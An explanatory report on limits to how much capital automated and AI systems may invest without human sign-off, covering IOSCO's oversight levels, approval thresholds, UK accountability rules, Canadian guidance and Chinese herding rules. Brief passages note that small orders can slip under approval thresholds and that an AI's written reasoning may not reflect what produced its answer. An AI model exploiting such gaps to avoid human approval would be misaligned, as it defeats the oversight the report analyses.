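# Limits on how much capital AI may invest without human approval

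## How automated systems invest, and where a person can approve or stop them

Automated investing is the use of software to choose investments, decide how much money to put into each, or buy and sell them. Asset managers, which invest for pension schemes, insurers and private savers, have automated parts of this work for decades. Some of the software follows fixed rules that a programmer wrote, and some uses machine learning to derive its rules from past data. Firms are now also trying out AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

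Limits on automated investing restrict how much money software can commit without a named person's prior approval. A limit can come from a regulator, the mandate (the contract or fund document that sets what a manager may do with clients' money), or the manager's internal rules. The most direct limit would cap the percentage of a fund's capital that software may invest without that approval, but no general law appears to set such a cap. The closest existing limits are Korea's annual limit on pension money managed by algorithms, Canada's "narrowly prescribed constraints" on automated decisions, limits on the size of single orders, and firms' own approval thresholds.

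### From data to a finished trade

A hypothetical fund has a net asset value (NAV, the value of its assets minus its debts) of €200 million. It picks from 600 listed companies, including a maker of industrial pumps. The fund already owns €1 million of the pump maker's shares, or 0.5% of NAV.

Overnight the software takes in new data, such as closing prices, company accounts, analysts' forecasts and perhaps the text of news stories. An automated scoring system (software that ranks or rates possible investments) then gives each of the 600 companies a number, such as its expected return over the next three months. The pump maker has just published good results and climbs from 140th place to 12th. The scores alone don't commit any money, but another program turns them into target amounts, subject to constraints such as a maximum holding in any one company or industry. The pump maker's target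 is 1.5% of NAV, or €3 million. The fund already holds €1 million, so it needs to buy €2 million more, or 50,000 shares at €40 each. An execution algorithm splits that order into, say, 100 lots of 500 shares and sends them to the exchange through the day to avoid pushing up the price.

People can intervene throughout this process, but what they can do changes at each stage. At the data stage, they choose the sources and can switch off a feed that looks wrong, but there is no investment yet to approve. At the scoring stage, an analyst who knows that a company's good results came from the one-off sale of a factory can overrule its ranking or exclude it. The list of target amounts is the first point at which anyone can approve a sum of money. After that, a manager or trader can still approve or refuse the specific order for 50,000 shares. Once the algorithm starts sending out the lots, a person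 can only stop the rest of the order. If a trader halts it after 60 lots, the fund has already bought 30,000 shares, and selling them means paying to trade again. The evening report lists completed trades, so it arrives too late for anyone to approve or stop them.

A firm's assurance that "a human approves our investments" may not mean that a person approves each one individually. An overnight run might change 80 holdings, all of which a person can approve with a single click on the target list. A committee might also have approved the scoring model last spring without approving any of the individual purchases that followed from it.

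Investment managers use AI far more for research than for building portfolios or trading. iAfrica's *82% of South African Investment Managers Use AI* covers a 2026 survey of 102 managers by the investment firm 27four. Among those that reported how they use AI, 90% used it for research and generating ideas, 21% for building portfolios and 2% for trading and execution. In S&P Global's *AI Enters the Investment Workflow*, market participants similarly said that AI shortens the time spent finding and summarising documents, while analysts and portfolio managers still make the decisions. Proprietary traders, which are firms that trade with their own money, use AI more directly in trading. *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), a report by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, found that among proprietary traders that used AI or soon would, 65% applied it to tuning their trading algorithms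 and 62% to predicting prices.

The other 98% in the South African figure do not necessarily trade by hand, because an execution algorithm that follows fixed rules is automated but probably isn't what most respondents mean by AI. The same gap between using AI and acting without approval affects nearly all the available figures.

### IOSCO's four levels of human involvement

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the international association of market regulators, published its *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* on 25 May 2026. The toolkit covers everything from older machine learning to AI agents. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes its tools as non-binding and non-prescriptive. The toolkit sorts AI systems by how much a person takes part in each decision. Mondaq's *Spotlight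 On AI In Financial Services* describes the four levels, and the pump purchase could be handled at any of them.

At the level IOSCO calls human-in-control, the system cannot act on its own output, and people decide whether to use that output. The portfolio manager sees the pump maker in 12th place with a target of €3 million. She then decides whether to buy and how much, and might enter an order for 25,000 shares herself or place no order.

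With a human in the loop, the system acts on a recommendation only if a person approves it. For example, the software might prepare an order for 50,000 shares and hold it in a queue until the fund's manager presses a button to send it. If she is away, the fund buys nothing.

A human-on-the-loop system acts unless a person stops it. For example, the software might show a fund manager an order for 50,000 shares at noon and send it at 12:30 unless she cancels it. If she is at lunch and doesn't see the order, the fund still buys the shares.

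A human-out-of-the-loop system acts without human involvement. It sends the order as soon as the target changes, and the manager learns of the €2 million purchase from the evening report.

The four cases differ in who has to act for the trade to happen, even if the manager's skill and her opinion of pumps are the same in each. For a limit on automated investing, the most important distinction is between in-the-loop, where a person must approve the trade, and on-the-loop, where it goes ahead unless a person cancels it. If the automated share is the part of a fund's capital committed without sign-off, it includes everything bought on-the-loop, even though a person could have vetoed it. An order that nobody cancelled looks the same in the records whether or not the manager studied it. She may in effect have approved an order that she studied and let run, but a firm that wanted to count this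 as approval would have to log her review separately, and at that point it may as well ask her to sign off.

The level of human oversight can differ at each step of the process, so one fund can have several levels at once. A manager who approves the target list in-the-loop will usually leave the timing and splitting of the order to an execution algorithm that runs without human input.

IOSCO drew up the levels to help supervisors judge risk. Human oversight is one factor they may weigh, along with the system's complexity and the harm a failure could do to clients and markets. According to Mondaq's summary, the underlying test is whether a person would detect a problem and be able to resolve it before harm occurs. The toolkit is not binding, so a fund that uses a human-out-of-the-loop system breaks no IOSCO rule, though it may break a national one.

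### Share caps, approval thresholds and pre-trade limits

In this field, "limit" has at least three meanings. A share cap is the maximum automated share, so it applies to a running total. An approval threshold is the size or risk above which the firm needs sign-off for a single decision. A pre-trade limit is a check outside the model that blocks any order beyond a set bound, whoever or whatever produced it.

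Suppose the €200 million fund has all three: a share cap of 10% of NAV (€20 million), an approval threshold of €1 million per order, and a pre-trade limit of €5 million per order. The €2 million pump order is over the threshold, so the manager has to approve it, and she does. The purchase then does not count toward the share cap, because a person approved it, and it passes the pre-trade check because it is below €5 million.

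If the software instead buys the same shares in four orders of €500,000 over four days, each order is under the threshold and nobody has to approve it, although the fund ends up in the same position. The share cap still applies to the total. If the fund already has €19 million invested without approval, the third order would take it past the €20 million cap, and the fund must stop or find someone to approve the order.

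Finally, suppose a data error adds a zero, making the order 500,000 shares worth €20 million. The pre-trade limit would block it even if a tired manager had approved it. The other two limits would not, because her approval satisfies the threshold and removes the order from the capped total. But a pre-trade limit on order size doesn't stop smaller orders from adding up. A thousand orders of €100,000 would all pass, and together they would move half the fund.

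The approval threshold is the closest of the three to current international guidance. The Financial Stability Board, which sets standards for financial regulators worldwide, published final guidance on managing AI risks on 15 October 2026. It calls on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, with more intensive oversight in higher-risk uses, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission takes a compatible position. It wants controls in proportion to an AI application's permissions and the damage it could cause, and does not ask for human approval of every output or action, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*, a Chinese-language news report. Because a trigger of this kind applies to single decisions, software could invest most of a fund over a year without ever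 reaching it.

### How much investing runs without approval

The main surveys count firms, AI systems or funds. They do not measure the share of money invested automatically, so readers have to estimate it from these counts.

The Dutch regulator, the AFM, surveyed 323 firms in the first half of 2025, mostly investment firms and fund managers, along with proprietary traders, trading venues and depositaries. It reported in April 2026 that 53% used AI or planned to within a year. The most common use was gathering information for analysis and decisions. The AFM defined AI agents as systems that act for a user with minimal or no human intervention; 78% of firms had no plans to use them in the coming year, and 89% had no formal policy on them. The AFM said it was unclear whether AI will come to make investment decisions autonomously. The survey counted every firm equally, regardless of how much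 money it manages. Larger managers used AI more, so firms with AI probably manage well over 53% of the money, but how much of it they invest without human approval is unknown.

Other surveys of firms found similar shares. The trade body EFAMA surveyed 125 European managers and found that 64% were running live AI (Knab, 2026, *EFAMA survey*). The consultancy Mercer surveyed 131 managers worldwide in February and March 2026 and found that 55% had AI in the investment process of at least one strategy. Most of them described its role as automation, efficiency or a "co-pilot", according to InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI*.

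The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, came closest to measuring the money involved, in *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025). Mondaq's article of the same title puts the total at just over €13 billion, or 0.1% of all assets in UCITS, the EU's standard type of retail fund. This total appears to cover funds that promote their use of AI to investors, and Finadium's *ESMA examines AI reality vs. hype for EU investment funds* notes that ESMA relied on firms' own assessments and disclosure documents. It would therefore leave out funds that use AI without advertising it and include funds that advertise AI but have a manager approve every trade, so the share of assets invested without human approval could be higher or lower than 0.1%.

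The most recent figures on how autonomous AI agents are come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and published on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 respondents, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 used agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. The categories overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent.

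The 46% deserves as much attention here as the 2% that press coverage has favoured, because an agent that executes actions within predefined rules need not wait for anyone's approval. Many of those agents probably have nothing to do with investing, since the most common types were office-productivity and coding tools, and the respondents include banks and insurers. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for activities such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. The Financial Times reported in November that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). That presumably refers to newer AI systems, since large banks and hedge funds have long run algorithms that place orders by rule.

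In late 2026, 80% of British respondents had agents, while 78% of Dutch respondents in early 2025 had no plans for any. More than a year of fast adoption separates the two surveys, and their definitions differ. The British figure includes agents that only make recommendations, which the AFM's wording would seem to exclude. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the British results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. Ten of those firms account for 43% of all the AI systems in the survey, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

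The 2% figure for 2026 is a share of firms, so it is not comparable with the 2% from the previous round in 2024, when the Bank and the FCA counted use cases, meaning separate applications of AI within a firm. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that one in 50 of those use cases involved fully autonomous decision-making. The matching figures therefore do not show that autonomy stayed the same. A share of use cases is also a poor measure of how much capital AI controls. A manager might have 50 AI applications, of which 49 draft emails and summarise reports and one trades a €200 million fund without human approval. Only 2% of the manager's use cases would be autonomous, even though AI trades the entire fund.

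## Why a person has to answer for an investment decision

Suppose the €200 million fund's software buys its €2 million of pump-maker shares without sign-off (a named person's approval before money is committed). The model ranked the company so highly only because a data feed had counted some of the company's sales twice. The shares soon lose half their value, which loses the clients €1 million. The clients want an explanation and perhaps compensation, and the regulator may want to punish someone, but the software has no money to repay the clients and can't be punished as a person can, by losing a career.

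The argument for holding a person responsible has four steps:

1. Clients entrust money to a firm because it holds a licence and has agreed to invest within a mandate. They can't check every decision, so they rely on someone having to answer for those decisions.
2. Software can't hold a licence, and a regulator can't sanction it.
3. The firm, and an identifiable person inside it, must therefore answer for what the software does.
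4. Nobody can properly answer for a decision without understanding it, so that person must understand it well enough to explain and challenge it.

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the board of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), cites statements by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, that AI systems have no legal personality. Under current law, therefore, nobody can sue or prosecute them. Debate about their legal status continues, but a change in the law would probably do little for clients. A court could collect damages from an AI system only if somebody had first given it money, and a firm could quickly replace a model that had been banned for life.

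Mills argues for holding individuals accountable as well as the firm, because a firm racing its competitors to adopt AI may treat a fine as one more cost. If launching an untested model early would bring in €20 million and the likely fine is €5 million, the launch is still profitable. The firm has the money to compensate clients and a licence to lose, but personal accountability also gives the people who decide on the launch something of their own to lose.

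The fourth step can demand more or less, depending on what "understand" means. A fund manager can know what data a model uses, that it favours companies with rising profits, and that it does badly when interest rates jump. She may still be unable to explain why the pump maker came 12th and not 15th. Requiring her to explain individual rankings would rule out a good deal of machine learning, and perhaps some human stock-picking. Requiring her to know how the model works in general is more reasonable, and closer to what the FCA expects.

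### The UK's Senior Managers Regime

UK law already makes financial firms name the people who answer for their business. The government introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, when confidence in financial regulation was low after the financial crisis, according to its consultation response *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). Each firm divides responsibility for the key areas of its business among senior managers and asks the FCA to approve them. A Statement of Responsibilities records what each manager is accountable for, so the regulator can identify who answers for an area if something goes wrong there.

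Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to prevent regulatory breaches in their areas. The test is how the manager behaved, so losing money isn't enough to fail it. Suppose two heads of investment had models that bought the pump maker because of the double-counted sales. One had arranged checks on the data feed and suspended the model the same morning an alert arrived. The other had ignored three emails about the fault. Their clients might lose the same amount, but only the second would struggle to show he had taken reasonable steps.

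The test as Mills describes it makes a person responsible for an area of business, and it does not require either of them to have approved the purchase. At a large asset manager, one person's area may include thousands of trades a day that she never sees, whether people or programs place them.

Firms have some choice over which senior manager answers for AI. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that firms don't need a dedicated senior manager for it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects the focus at many firms to be on the chief operations function, which normally covers technology. That seems a poor fit for an asset manager, because the head of operations may know whether the software is running properly, but the head of investments is better placed to judge whether the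 fund should put another €2 million into one pump maker. Unless the firm makes clear who is responsible for the model's decisions, each can blame the other.

The government and the regulators now want to halve the regime's regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability "robust", according to the same consultation response. Firms may have less paperwork, but they will still have to name an accountable person.

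### Where AI puts the regime under strain

The Mills Review is about consumer finance, and Mondaq's *FCA's Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* warns mainly wholesale firms not to assume that the review's findings apply directly to them. A fund sold to private savers is closer to the review's subject than a portfolio run for a large pension scheme, although the accountability regime covers managers of both.

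The review sorts uses of AI into five levels by the human's role. An operator uses AI as a tool, and a collaborator plans and acts with it. At the consultant level, AI recommends and the human decides. An approver authorises actions AI has prepared, much like the human in the loop in IOSCO's scheme. An observer monitors AI that acts continuously within agreed limits. This level covers human-on-the-loop systems and perhaps some with no human in the loop.

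Mills concludes that the Senior Managers Regime works well at the first three levels. At the approver level, accountability remains clear but oversight becomes harder. At the observer level, the manager is still accountable, but firms will probably find it difficult to produce evidence of "meaningful human control". The model may be too opaque for her to follow, its behaviour may drift as conditions change, or an outside supplier may update it without giving her much say.

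Human sign-off does not settle who is accountable for an investment decision, because a person who approves an order prepared by software still depends on the software's explanation of why the order makes sense. Accountability rules therefore work less smoothly in this case than when people make the decisions themselves.

The firms that responded to the review wanted to know how to comply with the accountability model as they automated more, and none wanted to change the model. Mills recommends that the FCA clarify what counts as reasonable steps and make sure firms can produce evidence of their controls, including tests that continue after a system goes live. He also acknowledges that the problem could ease, since future models may be less opaque and better testing tools may help managers show that they did their job.

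### What the FCA found, and why lawyers wanted more

The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in the use of AI on 19 October 2026. It had promised them in March after a recommendation from the Treasury Committee, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The examples include 20 short case studies and create no new requirements. The FCA calls them illustrative and plans to update them as the technology changes.

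Senior managers need to understand an AI system well enough to oversee and challenge its use in their part of the business, though they don't have to be technical experts, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). The FCA also considers it good practice for them to own the risks from the design stage. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes firms that started using AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them. When problems emerged, staff had no clear way to raise them or challenge decisions, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. These examples don't show how common such failures are.

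The FCA was more sceptical of human review than many firms might have expected. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that adding a reviewer does not automatically reduce risk, and that relying on manual checks can falsely reassure a firm while leaving the fault in the model. If good outcomes depend on a person stepping in, the firm should consider changing the model or the way it uses it. In the pump-maker case, that would mean repairing the data feed before hiring someone to spot the purchases it distorts.

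It is fairly clear that the FCA will not let a manager blame the model. *AI in asset management* (2026), a guide to the regulator's expectations by the accountancy firm Buzzacott, says the FCA will not accept the defence that "the black box made the decision". The wording is Buzzacott's, but it fits the FCA's position that firms remain responsible for their AI systems' outputs. It is much less clear what a manager must do to defend herself successfully.

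Lawyers raised this problem before the FCA published its examples. *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported in January that legal experts wanted the regulator to close gaps that could leave senior managers liable for AI failings. In March the CFA Institute (2026), a professional body for investment managers, asked for clearer expectations on "reasonable steps" and "meaningful oversight". It was concerned that firms could name an accountable person who did not deeply understand how the system worked. Some members of the trade body TheCityUK wanted non-binding examples based on realistic scenarios, while others wanted the FCA to clarify only problems for which there was evidence.

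The complaint continued after the FCA supplied examples. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* (2026) that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. He has a point. The head of investments at the €200 million fund wants to let the model place orders of up to €1 million by itself. The published accounts of the findings contain no figure she can compare that with, and they don't indicate whether she should review the model monthly or once a year, or what share of the fund she could leave to software and still be taking reasonable steps.

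The FCA has a reasonable case for not specifying a limit. A limit that suits a fund of large listed companies could be reckless for one that buys thinly traded bonds, and firms might treat any published number as permission to invest up to it. But the uncertainty falls on managers who face personal sanctions. They may respond by demanding sign-off on everything, since a record of approvals is the easiest evidence to produce, even though the FCA has warned firms against relying on such records.

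### Does someone have to approve each decision?

The four-step argument implies that a person must answer for the pump purchase, but not that she must have approved it. A chief investment officer answers for trades that her human colleagues place without asking her. She can answer for them because she chose the traders, set their limits, watches their results and can stop them from trading. If this oversight is enough for human traders, anyone who wants a person to approve every automated trade has to explain why it isn't enough for software.

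When a firm delegates an investment decision to a human trader, it adds another person who can answer for the trade, since a trader who buys recklessly can be questioned, dismissed or banned, but delegating to software adds no such person. The firm can partly make up for this by holding someone who built or tested the model responsible, but that person may work for a supplier or may have left by the time the model makes a bad purchase.

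Sign-off fills the gap by making a person responsible before any loss occurs. Without it, once the pump maker's shares have fallen, the data team can blame the model, the model's developers can blame the data, and the trader can say that he only sent the order. This isn't always bad faith. Knowledge of an AI system, and accountability for it, are often scattered across technology, operations, compliance and risk teams, according to an article on Mondaq about AI and company culture. A person who has to sign the order has a reason to question those teams before the fund invests the money.

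If a firm records what the person approving an investment saw, when she saw it and what she changed, it can later show how she exercised control. According to National Law Review, the FCA found that some firms had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation.

Human approval delays orders, which can be useful when the software is wrong. If a faulty data feed produces 80 bad orders overnight, a manager who has to approve them in the morning could stop the whole batch. Without her, the fund might own the shares before anyone has looked at the orders. The delay is a drawback when the orders are good, and a bigger one when the fund urgently needs to sell.

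A firm can get much of this accountability without having a person approve each order, though. It can name the person responsible for a model before the model goes live and automatically store the reasons for every trade. A pre-trade limit can stop a €20 million mistake faster than a person can. The distinctive benefit of sign-off is that someone considers whether a particular purchase makes sense. This is most useful for large, unusual decisions that are hard to reverse, and adds very little when the order is one of 100 small lots.

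### Responsibility for the whole process

Officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) have warned that human oversight of individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, according to Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. They want institutions to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process in which they use generative AI, as they would have done before it existed.

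If a fund's software changed 80 holdings every trading day, it would make about 20,000 decisions a year. At two minutes each, approving them would take about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work. Even a reviewer who put in those hours could miss a fault that shows up only across many orders. For example, one wrong assumption about interest rates might lead the software to buy slightly too much of every industrial company. Each order would look sensible, but together they would give the fund a large bet that nobody intended. Someone responsible for the whole process would be more likely to check the combined position.

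Firms have voiced similar doubts. In February, *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that industry participants had described traditional validation and control methods as under strain as generative and agentic systems move into core processes. Firms have an interest in saying so, because reviewers are expensive, but the point is harder to dismiss when officials who would not save that money make it too.

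Still, the officials were talking about generative AI, which can produce a plausible but false summary of a company's accounts. A rule-based scoring model has different faults, although the problem of numbers is the same. Making someone responsible for the process also leaves room for human sign-off on individual decisions. The FSB's October guidance calls on firms to decide when an agent must seek human approval, and the person responsible for the process could make that choice. She might require approval for any order above €1 million and for any purchase in a country where the fund has never invested, and allow the rest without review.

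A manager can be named "responsible for the whole process" without ever having looked at it. The CFA Institute worried about this gap between formal accountability and real understanding. To answer for the process in any useful sense, she would have to know how the firm tested the model and what limits apply to it, see the results regularly, and have the power to switch it off.

### When a reviewer only absorbs the blame

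Suppose the fund does require sign-off on every order and gives the job to a junior analyst. The software sends her 80 orders at 7:30 and the market opens at 8:00, so she has about 22 seconds for each. She can't see what the model based each order on, and her boss complains when orders go out late. On the day of the pump purchase, she clicks "approve" 80 times. When the shares fall, her name is on the order, and the firm can truthfully tell its clients that a person approved it.

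Her approval made her easier to blame without giving her any real control over the fund. It may even have made the fund less safe, if colleagues stopped checking the data because they assumed she would catch any errors. A later section covers the evidence on how well reviewers catch errors, but it is unfair to make even an excellent analyst answer for a decision when the firm withheld the time and information she needed to make it.

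Distance from a decision can also make a person less willing to intervene. The culture article on Mondaq argues that people stop problems partly because they feel the work is theirs, and that this feeling fades when an opaque system makes the decisions and several departments share responsibility for that system. An analyst who receives the pump maker as item 37 on a list might be less likely to question its oddly high sales than one who chose the company herself.

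The UK regime offers some protection here, because a senior manager can't pass her own responsibility down to the analyst. If she set up a review that left 22 seconds per order, she would have trouble defending it as a reasonable step, especially now that the FCA has warned against box-ticking. But she can end up in the same position as the analyst, because she may depend on a supplier's model that she can't inspect, and Mills is clear that individuals remain accountable even where some of a model's behaviour is outside their direct control. Under the regime, she must do what she reasonably can, which might include refusing to use the model. The lawyers would like to know whether a regulator would expect that of her when her competitors all use similar models.

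### A concealed error at AXA Rosenberg

A US case involving the asset manager AXA Rosenberg shows who can be held liable when a model fails. The firm used quantitative models to build clients' portfolios, and a coding error in its risk model disabled one of the components that managed risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that after an employee discovered the error, Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder, told colleagues to keep quiet about it and not to fix it immediately. When clients asked about poor results, the firm did not tell them about the error.

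In 2011 the SEC brought cases against the firm and its affiliates and, separately, against Rosenberg. All of them settled without admitting or denying the findings. The companies compensated clients for their losses from the faulty model and paid a penalty. Rosenberg also paid a penalty and accepted a ban from the industry. He was punished for hiding the fault, but the UK regime could in principle reach further, to a senior manager who had concealed nothing but had failed to take reasonable steps to have the model checked. The section on monitoring covers a later SEC case against the hedge fund manager Two Sigma, which also concerned weaknesses in models.

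Sign-off on each trade would probably not have helped AXA Rosenberg's clients. A portfolio manager reviewing the orders would have seen ordinary companies in plausible amounts, because the fault lay in how the model weighed risks across the whole portfolio. The employee who examined the code found it. This supports the officials who want someone to be responsible for the whole process, but their approach has a weakness, because the person with the most authority over the model kept the error quiet. Whoever finds a fault also needs a way to report it to someone who doesn't answer to the model's owner.

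## What regulators allow an automated system to decide

The head of investments at the €200 million fund is accountable for what its software buys, but few regulators have said which purchases she may leave to it. Canadian regulators have come closest. The Canadian Securities Administrators' *CSA Staff Notice and Consultation 11-348* (2024) covers the uses of AI in investing one at a time, from research to running a whole portfolio.

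The Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA) is the umbrella group for Canada's provincial and territorial securities regulators. Their staff issued the notice on 5 December 2024 to explain how existing securities law applies to AI. The notice creates no new legal requirements, but firms still have good reason to follow it, because the regulators' staff also review registration applications and carry out inspections.

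### Canada: from research to running the portfolio

Canada registers both investment firms and the individuals who advise clients or manage their money. These individuals must meet proficiency standards, and they remain responsible for their decisions even when the service relies mainly on AI. It therefore matters how much of the decision-making the registered person still does.

Suppose a Toronto firm manages the fund. Its software ranks the pump maker 12th, and the registered portfolio manager considers the ranking and buys €2 million of shares. The CSA's staff do not regard this kind of decision support as "inherently problematic". The firm must have taken reasonable steps to check the AI's sources, and the manager must treat the output as an input to her own decision and never act on it automatically. A manager who approves 80 holdings with one click may be acting automatically, but the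 staff give no test for whether she has made her own decision.

Regulators worry less about execution, because an AI system that splits an order into 100 lots does not judge suitability, meaning whether an investment fits the client's needs and tolerance for risk. The firm still has to understand the system well enough for a person to notice errors and correct them in time.

The staff would also accept automatic trades by software "with human oversight but without direct human intervention", as long as the software's decisions stay within "narrowly prescribed constraints". Their examples are rebalancing (trading to bring a portfolio back to preset proportions), hedging strategies that need continual adjustment, and high-frequency trading on prescribed data.

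These constraints limit the kind of decision the software can make but set no maximum amount. Suppose the fund's mandate calls for 60% shares and 40% bonds, and a rally lifts the shares to 63%, or €126 million. To return to 60%, the software must sell €6 million of shares and buy bonds. That is three times the size of the pump-maker order, but the staff give rebalancing as an example of an acceptable automated decision because a person chose the 60% and the software only restores it. The pump-maker purchase is smaller but harder to fit within the constraints. The firm could argue that a list of 600 companies and a maximum holding are constraints too, but they leave the software to choose what to buy.

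The staff are stricter about clients' money than about a firm's own. When a firm trades for itself, they see much the same issues as in execution. For client accounts, they consider it problematic to let AI determine suitability or make trading decisions unless the firm can assure "a high degree of explainability". Without that, the firm may be unable to show that it understood and controlled the decisions, and regulators would struggle to oversee them. Elsewhere in the notice, the staff ask for the highest degree of explainability feasible for the type of system. A neural network might meet that second standard, by being as explainable as any neural network can be, and still fall short of "high".

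A firm that wants to automate decisions in this limited way should consult the staff well before launch and show that it has dealt with their concerns. The staff may then recommend conditions on the firm's registration, and they aim to treat firms with similar systems alike. Canadian regulators could in principle impose a share cap on a particular firm as one of these conditions, though the notice doesn't mention one.

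The staff see a precedent in older trading algorithms, which follow predetermined rules. Firms that use them are responsible for their design and performance, and must monitor them in real time, review trades afterwards and adjust the system where necessary. The staff think this arrangement could extend to AI that is explainable enough, with the amount of human intervention depending on the system's autonomy. They also define "human-in-the-loop" more loosely than IOSCO does. Their definition covers people who can effectively monitor a system's inputs or outputs before use, so a Canadian firm could claim to have a human in the loop without requiring anyone to approve each trade.

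The staff concede that software may be able to pick investments and manage a portfolio at its own discretion, with no registered individual making the ultimate decisions, but they think a firm using it would find it challenging to show that it complies with the law. "At the current stage of development", they do not believe AI can replace the registered decision-maker and consistently satisfy requirements such as suitability, or reliably produce the results clients want. This opinion does not ban such systems, but a firm that used one would be attempting something its regulators believe the technology cannot yet do.

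### What the industry wanted instead

The CSA also asked for comments on whether the rules should accommodate AI that manages money at its own discretion. The Portfolio Management Association of Canada (2025), whose roughly 320 member firms manage more than $3.5 trillion, called that question premature. Most of its members used AI for administrative work or not at all, and the association knew of none that let AI run portfolios. It agreed that firms could not yet remove registered individuals from the investment process.

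In the same answer, however, the association asked regulators to permit AI-driven advice and discretionary management once a system proves as reliable as people. This standard is fair in principle, since a fund manager doesn't have to be infallible to get a licence. It is hard to apply to investment returns, because a model that beats human managers for three years may have been lucky. It would be easier to apply to, for example, how often a portfolio breaches its mandate. The association also wanted people to step in when monitoring finds an exception, instead of constantly validating what the AI does.

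The Canadian Advocacy Council of CFA Societies Canada (2025), which speaks for more than 21,000 investment professionals, accepted the guidance on decision support and limited automation, but only as a temporary measure. For systems that automate much of the investment process, it wanted regulators to grant targeted exemptions and run sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) rather than rely on "prohibitions that may not age well". Its openness to such systems is more persuasive than a software vendor's would be, because some of its members might lose work to them.

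The council also doubted that a person should review every output before a firm acts on it, and suggested that a second AI system, built differently from the first, could do some of the monitoring. It asked whether a firm could satisfy the regulators by explaining the data, the settings, the treatment of exceptions and the checks on outputs, without being able to trace an individual decision. If so, much machine learning could qualify for limited automation.

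AI has advanced a lot since the staff wrote about its "current stage". The Bank of England's 2026 survey found that firms were already running agents that act within predefined rules. In October 2026 Chia Der Jiun, the head of Singapore's financial regulator, described a world in which agents increasingly "initiate and execute financial transactions" (Tan, 2026, *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*).

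The 2024 opinion's account of what AI can do is therefore out of date. But the staff also questioned whether a firm could show that it understood and controlled each client's investments, and a more capable model isn't necessarily easier to explain. The council saw some improvement here in models that write out their reasoning, although a written explanation can differ from what produced the answer.

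The Canadian Securities Administrators' staff said in *Applicability of Canadian Securities Laws and the use of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) that their views might change as the technology did. They do not appear to have revised the notice since. In early 2026, the British Columbia regulator's entry for the notice listed only the original version.

### China: when models sell together

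Canadian regulatory staff were mainly concerned with the client whose money the software invests. China's central bank and three other agencies had already given another reason for human intervention in their April 2018 guiding opinions on asset management. One of the regulators' concerns in Article 23, which deals with AI, is herding, where many investors make the same trade at the same time.

Suppose 30 funds use similar models and each holds €3 million of the pump maker's shares. The company publishes bad results, and every model cuts its target to zero. The funds now have €90 million of shares to sell in a market where perhaps €10 million are traded on a normal day. The price collapses, and models that treat falling prices as a warning start selling shares in other industrial companies. Every order is within the €5 million pre-trade limit from the earlier example. A manager who reviewed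 her own fund's order would probably find it sensible, but she can't see the other 29 orders that create the danger.

Under the 2018 opinions, firms must report their models' main parameters and main asset-allocation logic to the regulator. They should avoid algorithms so similar that they worsen market swings. If flaws in a model cause herding that threatens market stability, the firm must intervene manually and adjust or shut down the AI business. The software may therefore trade without human approval until such an emergency occurs.

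The duty to intervene falls on firms that know little about one another's positions, so a firm may not discover that it is part of a herd until prices are already falling. The reporting duty could help, since a regulator that has the logic of many models can look for similarities among them. It is less clear that intervention would calm the market, because people herd too, and a frightened manager who takes over from the software could well keep selling.

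The 2018 text ranks below a statute, but Chinese regulators enforced it, and asset managers had to restructure many products to comply. On 18 June 2026 the National Financial Regulatory Administration, which supervises banks and insurers, issued guidance on AI that also covers banks' wealth-management companies and insurers' asset managers. It does not cover securities firms or mutual-fund managers, which have a different regulator. The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer reproduces the guidance in Chinese and English in *国家金融监督管理总局发布 《关于银行业保险业人工智能安全开发应用的指导意见》* (2026).

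The new guidance also tells institutions to address the risk that similar investment strategies amplify market swings, but it goes further than the 2018 opinions on who decides. An institution's risk-management committee must approve any high-risk use of AI before it starts. The institution must then have people supervise and intervene at key points, define when it will shut the system down in an emergency, and keep a backup system or manual process ready. In high-risk uses, AI that is not explainable enough may only assist, and a person must make the final decision.

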